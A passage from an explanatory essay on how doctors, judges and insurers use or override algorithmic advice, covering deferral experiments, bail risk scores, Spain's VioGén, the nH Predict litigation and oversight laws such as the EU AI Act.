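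Doctors who saw the warning signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. That figure averages over sound and flawed advice, so it can't be used to tell whether the signals also led doctors to reject sound advice. If the signals didn't change scores on the three sound cases, the gain on the flawed ones was about 15 points, or about 20 if they lowered scores on the sound cases by 5 points. A hospital would want to know the effect on sound cases, because its software will give far more sound advice than flawed.

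Another reason to expect less from this warning in practice is that a person put the errors into these recommendations, and three strong models had a fair chance of spotting them. ChatGPT's own mistakes may be harder to catch this way, since models trained on similar material can share them, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either one might account for the gain.

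### When to withhold advice

Software that detects when its advice is doubtful can show nothing, tell the doctor that the decision is hers (which researchers call deferral), or show the advice but slow her down, for example with a warning she has to read first. A chatbot can also ask for more facts about the patient, which *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) treats as separate from handing the case to a clinician.

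The simplest rule is to show advice only where it lowers the expected number of errors. Within some type of case, let *A* be the share in which only the AI is right and *D* the share in which only the doctor is right. If she adopts good advice with probability *g* and falls for bad advice with probability *m*, advice helps when

*g* × *A* > *m* × *D*.

With the rates from the 46 physicians (*g* = 0.643 and *m* = 0.354), *A* has to be only a little more than half of *D* for advice to help. Advice can thus help even where the AI is less accurate than the doctor, if she can tell its right answers from its wrong ones reasonably well. A rule that withheld the AI's advice wherever the doctor was more accurate would lose some of that benefit. The calculation counts all errors equally and assumes, perhaps wrongly, that *g* and *m* stay the same across types of case. The potential gain can also be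 small. In Dane County, the best selective rule that Ben-Michael and colleagues found hardly improved on the judge.

The rule also assumes that a doctor who gets no advice decides as she would if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 hospital clinicians, about three-quarters of them physicians. Each chose treatments for nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, some clinicians saw a prediction for every condition, while others saw some predictions replaced by the message "the model defers to you". The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones.

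These are the results for the conditions where the AI's prediction was one that the system would hide:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needless treatment (false positives) | Missed treatment (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce missed treatment. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the software gives heart failure a high score and defers on pneumonia. A clinician may treat the heart failure but forget the antibiotics, either because she focuses on the prediction she can see or because she reads the missing one as a "no". All the clinicians had ticked a box confirming that deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, so telling them this is evidently not enough.

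The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference from that baseline. The study also hid wrong predictions almost perfectly. A real system can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will show some wrong ones.

### Uncertainty that falls unevenly

Withholding doubtful advice can also treat groups differently, because a model is often less certain about people who are scarce in its training data or have thin records. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine this risk for loans and for predictions of reoffending. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

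*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 when the predicted probability *p* is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%. A system that intervenes when *H* is at least 0.97 will do so for predictions between roughly 40% and 60%.

Suppose 10% of group A and 30% of group B fall in that range. If the system withholds those predictions, people in group B will get an unaided decision three times as often as people in group A. In a court like the one in the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than the algorithm, that could mean more mistakes about group B. And if the model's probabilities are right on average but wrong for group B, the system will also withhold predictions in the wrong cases.

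Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the prediction with a yellow flag. They argue that this is more likely to satisfy Britain's Equality Act 2010, because the decision-maker still has access to the same information for everyone. They base this on legal analysis, without an experiment, and leave open whether flags lead to better decisions. Group B would still get three times as many flags, and a judge who treats a flag as a reason for caution may detain more people from Group B.

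Entropy is also a poor guide when the cutoff for acting is far from 50%. If a hospital tests everyone with a heart attack risk above 2%, the decision is easy for a patient at 50% and hard for one at 2%, where *H* is only 0.14. How doubtful a case is depends on how close the risk is to the cutoff and how reliably the model can place the risk on one side of it.

### When departing from advice is costly

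Advice can change a decision without changing anyone's beliefs, because a judge may fear more blame for a bad outcome if she went against a recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the consequences of this mathematically.

Without a recommendation, the judge's cutoff for setting bail is the familiar *c* / (1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm of a needless bail order relative to a rearrest. Now suppose the algorithm recommends bail, and a rearrest after she overrides it costs her an extra *k* in blame. Her cutoff falls to

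*c* / (1 + *c* + *k*).

If the algorithm recommends release and she would suffer the same extra loss for a needless bail order, the cutoff rises to (*c* + *k*) / (1 + *c* + *k*). With *c* and *k* both equal to 1, the cutoff is normally 50%, 33% after a recommendation of bail, and 67% after a recommendation of release. She follows the recommendation whenever she puts the risk between 33% and 67%. For example, if something she learned in court leads her to put a defendant's risk at 40%, below the normal cutoff, she will still set bail if the algorithm recommended it.

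If judges are afraid to override advice to detain, one remedy is for the algorithm to give that advice only in clearer cases. Another is to add a "don't know" category for the cases in which the algorithm is least sure. The judge then learns that the risk is middling and remains free to use what she knows. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding even a numerical score can improve decisions, despite the lost information, because people tend to read a high number as a recommendation.

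The assumption about blame fits Albright's results from Kentucky and what judges told Esthappan. But the paper doesn't test its model on people, and a court would have to know roughly how large *k* is to choose the right remedy. The model also assumes that silence has no further effect on a judge who has drawn the correct inference from it, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study seem to have taken silence as a reason not to treat.

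### Predicting what the decision would change

A risk score doesn't estimate what bail would change, only what will happen without it. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, argue that a score should cover both, and sort defendants into four types:

| Type | If released without bail | If given bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No rearrest | No rearrest |
| Preventable | Rearrest | No rearrest |
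| Backlash | No rearrest | Rearrest |
| Hopeless | Rearrest | Rearrest |

Suppose two groups of 100 defendants each have a 40% risk of rearrest if released. Bail would prevent all 40 rearrests in the first group and none in the second, but a perfect risk score would be the same for both. If a bail order does *c* times as much harm as a rearrest, regardless of what the defendant then does, bail is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of rearrest by more than *c*, however high or low that risk was to begin with.

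Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because each person gets only one decision. Imai and colleagues therefore assume that the value of a decision is a sum of separate parts, one for each possible decision and its outcome. Under this assumption, they need to know only the risk of rearrest under each decision, not each defendant's type.

To illustrate the method, they use a randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Judges there decide without a hearing, from a file that includes the arresting officer's sworn account. The researchers had the same files, which makes it more plausible that they could account for whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome. These judges were far harsher than the PSA's recommendations, whereas judges in Dane County were more lenient. In the trial, when the PSA recommended release without bail, judges released about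 20% of people if they had not seen the recommendation and about 28% if they had.

The paper sets out a framework but does not build a usable score. Building one may be hard, because estimating how bail changes behaviour takes much more data than estimating risk, especially if the effect is small. If bail keeps only about 5% of people out of trouble, as Griffin and colleagues estimated for Dane County, a judge's most useful override may be to decline bail for a high-risk person whose behaviour it wouldn't change.

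### Telling people that the AI may be biased

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide more fairly when a chart shows them an AI's racial bias. Forty-eight Americans, none chosen for expertise in parole, granted or denied parole to invented candidates whose criminal records the researchers had balanced across race and sex. The AI was simulated and was right exactly half the time, and its bias charts were generated from random numbers.

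| | No AI | AI | AI with bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

The paper concludes that the charts made decisions fairer. But it measures each participant's gap as an absolute number, and such gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows. Someone with eight decisions judges only four Black and four white candidates, so getting three right in one group and two in the other produces a gap of 25 points. The last row of the table shows the gaps expected if participants are right 60% of the time regardless of the candidate's race. The observed gaps are no larger than these in any condition. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the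 unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but this calculation suggests that those unequal numbers could produce the whole pattern.

The paper also reports that 63% of parole denials were correct with the charts and 45% without AI. But people who are right 60% of the time on an evenly balanced set of candidates must be right in more than half of their denials overall. So the 45% is probably another effect of averaging over very few decisions. A fair test would give every participant the same number of decisions in each condition and use charts that describe a real bias.

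### Real patients, long use and group differences

Doctors may treat advice differently when the patient is real. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics that looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their own. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is some evidence against blind copying, but the notes would also look alike if the assessments had little influence on doctors. The comparison also did not test what doctors do with wrong advice.

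The experiments on doctors were also short. Jabbour and colleagues' survey took about 20 minutes and the traffic-light trial about 75. Over months, doctors might learn what a deferral means, or they might start dismissing orange lights the way they dismiss other alerts. In the deferral study, missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by only 2 among those who had, which may be a sign of learning. But the clinicians who had used one were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

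Almost no research has examined how changing what doctors see affects disparities between patients. Six written cases are too few to compare groups of patients, and a change that raises average accuracy could still widen a gap. For example, asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may stop a biased AI from changing a correct diagnosis, but it may just as easily lead doctors to keep a biased first impression when the AI is right. Researchers could test this by showing doctors matched cases that differ only in the patient's group, and varying the warning or when the AI's advice appears. Courts lack even a basic experiment on display. The trials in Dane County and Utah varied whether judges received the PSA, but not how it presented its advice.

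## Rules that make overriding harder or easier

Rules can make it harder or easier for a judge or doctor to override a recommendation, even when the information she sees stays the same. Virginia's sentencing judges did not have to explain why they ignored a recommendation, and Kentucky's bail judges had to give only a word or two of explanation. New Jersey's bail law requires a judge who departs from the recommendation to explain why in the release order.

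A small extension of the cutoff formula shows which overrides such a rule discourages. Let a rearrest cost 1 and a needless bail order cost *c*, as before, and let writing a reason cost the judge *r* in effort. She pays *r* whatever the defendant later does. If the algorithm recommends release, she will set bail only when she puts the risk above

(*c* + *r*) / (1 + *c*),

and if it recommends bail, she will release only when she puts the risk below (*c* − *r*) / (1 + *c*). With *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.2, those cutoffs are 60% and 40%. Between them she follows the algorithm.

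Requiring a written reason therefore removes the overrides the judge was least sure about. That helps if she is usually right when she feels sure, but a judge who is wrongly convinced that an out-of-state address means a defendant will flee will write that down and override anyway. A court can also require reasons only for harsh overrides. Her cutoff for setting bail then rises to 60% after a recommendation to release but stays at 50% after a recommendation of bail, because she can release the defendant without giving a reason.

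Requiring a supervisor's approval for an override takes more effort but adds a second opinion. It can also discourage good overrides. Allegheny's hotline workers corrected most faulty scores, but they were slightly more likely to follow the score when they needed approval not to investigate.

### Judges who follow recommendations more often

Most American courts that use pretrial tools let judges ignore them, and many judges do, including those in New York City. Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) studied a large county in the southeastern United States and found little sign that a new tool shortened detention or increased release without money bail. This was mainly because judges often replaced the tool's recommendation with something more punitive.

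*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined what might happen if judges followed such a tool more often. It compared judges by how often they followed recommendations to release. About 15% of judges did so less than 40% of the time, and 22% did so more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the tool often gave more weight than it did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped to predict how often she followed the tool, but half of the variation was not explained by anything the researchers observed about the judges.

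The judges who followed the tool most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least. Yet the share of defendants who reoffended did not differ between the two groups, and racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that judges who seldom followed the recommendations could release more people and reduce racial disparities without affecting public safety if they followed them more often.

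The reoffending comparison covers everyone assigned to a judge, including those she detained, which avoids part of the selective labels problem. Suppose a strict judge releases 25 of her 100 defendants and a lenient one releases 75 of hers. If 20% of the additional 50 people offended, the lenient judge's total number of reoffenders should be 10 higher. If the totals don't differ, the additional people may have been very low-risk, detention may only have postponed their offences, or detention may have made some people more likely to offend later, offsetting the offences it prevented.

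The comparison is fair only if the two groups of judges had similar defendants, and judges who serve different areas may not have had them. The result on race is also hard to interpret, because a gap in percentage points tends to shrink whenever detention becomes rarer. If a judge who detains 60% of Black defendants and 45% of white defendants cut both rates by two-thirds, the gap would fall from 15 points to 5, but Black defendants would still be a third more likely to be detained.

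The study looks at recommendations to release, so following the tool is nearly the same as releasing more people. The results are therefore weaker evidence that the tool chooses the right people than that strict judges could safely release more people. These judges also didn't have to follow the tool. Judges who must follow a recommendation they dislike might respond as judges did in the county Copp and colleagues studied, by adding conditions or money bail wherever the rule allows.

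### A police score that officers can only raise

Spain has a stricter rule for VioGén, the software its police have used since 2007 to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the man and the woman's circumstances, and VioGén assigns a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. The officer can raise the level but cannot lower it. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation (2022) reported that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases.

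That figure doesn't reliably measure how much officers trust the software, because it leaves out some of their disagreement. Suppose officers think the risk level is too low in 5 of 100 cases and too high in 10. They can raise the 5 but can't lower the 10, so the records show 95% agreement even though officers disagreed with the software 15% of the time. Officers also answer the questions that produce the score. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger can choose the more serious answer wherever a question leaves room for judgment, and the records don't show this as an override.

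A rule that lets officers raise a risk score but not lower it makes sense if missing a dangerous man is far worse than protecting a woman who would have been safe. But police have a limited number of officers, so protection they can't withdraw from one woman may not be available for another. The rule also helps a woman whose score is too low only if her officer notices. It is hard to tell from outcomes how often officers fail to notice, since a woman who comes to no harm may have been safe anyway or may have been kept safe by the protection.

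### Length-of-stay targets and nH Predict

An employer can set targets that discourage overrides without forbidding them. This is the central allegation about nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. The tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, which sells private plans under Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people.

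naviHealth's formal rules make it easy to give a patient more time than the tool predicts. Care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, may approve further care, but only a doctor may refuse it. But in 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the tool predicted, according to internal documents obtained by the news outlet STAT and described in a report reposted by the AI Incident Database. In 2023 the target became 1%. Those who missed it faced discipline or dismissal, and one former case manager said that naviHealth fired her for missing it and for falling behind with paperwork.

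A 1% target leaves little room for judgment, even if it applies to a whole caseload rather than to each patient. If a coordinator has 20 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, their predicted stays total 340 days and her margin is 3.4 days. If one patient needs an extra week, she misses the target unless others leave early.

A doctor's review could still protect that patient if it were independent. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that the company's medical reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued that patients needed longer. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, found a record in which a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer qualified for coverage. The patient in that record was covered by another insurer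 that used naviHealth, so the record is evidence of how naviHealth's doctors worked but not direct evidence about UnitedHealth's own members.

UnitedHealth Group denies that it uses the tool to refuse care. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that only the company's roughly 122 medical directors make such decisions, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Care coordinators who follow patients during a nursing-home stay use the predictions to plan for discharge, for example by arranging help at home.

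The coordinators also use the predictions to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs care, though the company says the schedule depends on their own clinical judgment. The tool could therefore influence refusals even if no doctor ever looks at it. Suppose two patients recover at the same speed, but the tool predicts 14 days for one and 24 for the other. A coordinator who follows the predictions will review the first patient ten days earlier, which gives a doctor an earlier chance to refuse.

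### Where the nH Predict case stands

Patients and families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims go ahead. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

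The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence that could settle the dispute about targets. This includes documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-hospital care, going back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth's plans used the tool. The company does not have to disclose the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusals of post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That rise can't be attributed to the tool alone, because a new company with its own staff and procedures took over the reviews at the same time.

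No court has yet decided whether the tool replaced doctors' judgment. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the patients argue that they overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised human review. On 1 September 2026 the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can block claims for damages over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because in its September *Scheduling Order* the court extended one deadline and told both sides to propose changes to others.

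The 90% error rate that news reports often give for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit and is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 refusals would not be reviewed. The share of all refusals that were wrong could therefore be almost anything, and people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal.

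### Telling doctors who is responsible

Liability can make a doctor more or less willing to override a tool. American courts generally judge malpractice by whether the doctor acted as a reasonable colleague would have, so following a tool does not excuse a bad decision. But the tool's advice may stay on file even if she rejects it, which is why two radiologists in the aneurysm study felt they had to follow up spots that the tool had flagged but they doubted.

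Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling doctors who is responsible for a diagnosis affects how well they diagnose. Ninety-six licensed doctors in China each diagnosed ten written cases. For each case, they gave an initial diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer if the two differed. A control group saw no statement about responsibility. Other groups read that the doctor was fully responsible, or that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A "dynamic" group saw reminders of responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's.

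| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| Full | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Equal | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

Making doctors fully responsible had no detectable benefit. The dynamic group beat the control group by 12.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 4.3 to 20.7. Chance could explain the equal group's lower accuracy but probably not its much larger confidence gap.

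The small gap of 4 points in the dynamic group is probably the difference between the doctors' average confidence and their average accuracy. It does not mean that they knew which of their diagnoses were wrong. They got 28% of cases wrong, so a gap of 4 points in each case would have required almost perfect knowledge of their errors.

It's also unclear why the dynamic reminders worked. Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups started out about equally accurate and revised their answers about equally often, but their final accuracy differed by 22 points. The dynamic group must have been much better at telling good advice from bad, or chance played a part, which is quite possible with 24 doctors in each group. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the doctors felt. The statements carried no legal consequences, and doctors who saw such reminders every day might come to dismiss them like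 any other alert.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a standard for how often overrides should be right.

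The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for uses such as policing and courts, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date until as late as December 2027 and the second until as late as August 2028. The dates that now apply depend on the final text of that amendment.

Laws in the United States more often specify who must decide. A 2025 Virginia law reserves decisions about bail, sentencing and parole to the judge or other responsible official, and lets people challenge an AI tool's recommendation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing but not to let it determine the sentence. Since 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision that care is not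 medically necessary. That law covers insurers regulated by the state. Private Medicare plans instead follow federal rules that require insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and have a suitable professional review refusals based on medical necessity.

These laws leave most of the details open. Garrett and Monahan write in *Judging Risk* that American criminal justice lacks the detailed regulation found in other areas of law, such as standards for reviewing how a judge used an assessment. An appeal court can check that a judge made the decision but has little basis for ruling that the judge gave a score too much or too little weight.

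### Can people do what these laws ask?

Ben Green, who ran the online experiment on risk scores and race with Chen, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that they rely on people to catch algorithms' errors, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool and then blame front-line staff when it fails. Scores can protect judges in a similar way. Esthappan found that judges cited scores selectively to justify harsh decisions.

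A legal duty to oversee an AI may encourage bad overrides. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes research in which people working with an AI more accurate than they were often did worse than the AI alone. The article suggests that people who are legally responsible feel they need to contribute something, so accepting good advice seems wrong to them.

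Human oversight has also been a poor safeguard against discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one designed to be fair. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, though their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The clinicians who followed a biased model's instructions to call the police also failed to filter out its bias.

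Allegheny's hotline workers, who had good records and formed a view before seeing the score, are a counterexample. The skill gap between bail judges also means some people can do what the law expects. Green's argument is strongest against a law that assumes everyone has this ability, whether or not their court or hospital provides the conditions for it.

There are other reasons to keep a person in charge, even if she predicts no better than the tool. One is accountability. A defendant can appeal against a judge's reasons, and UnitedHealth's patients still have a legal case because the company promised that people would decide. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, argues that justice can also require someone to consider each case individually, including facts that no designer thought to include. A person can also show mercy, as Virginia's judges did when they spared young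 defendants the longer sentences that their scores implied.

None of these reasons justifies every override. A five-minute hearing without a lawyer gives a defendant little chance to be heard, and a care coordinator who has to meet a 1% target has little freedom to act on what a patient tells her. A court could let judges depart from a score out of mercy but not because they think they can predict better. But a judge who thinks a young man is safer than his score could still override it by saying that the man deserves a second chance, and nobody could tell that mercy wasn't the real reason.

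Green would require an agency, before it adopts a tool, to justify using it, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review. Dane County came closer to this than most places by running a randomised trial, but it planned to extend the PSA to all eligible defendants without waiting for the final results.
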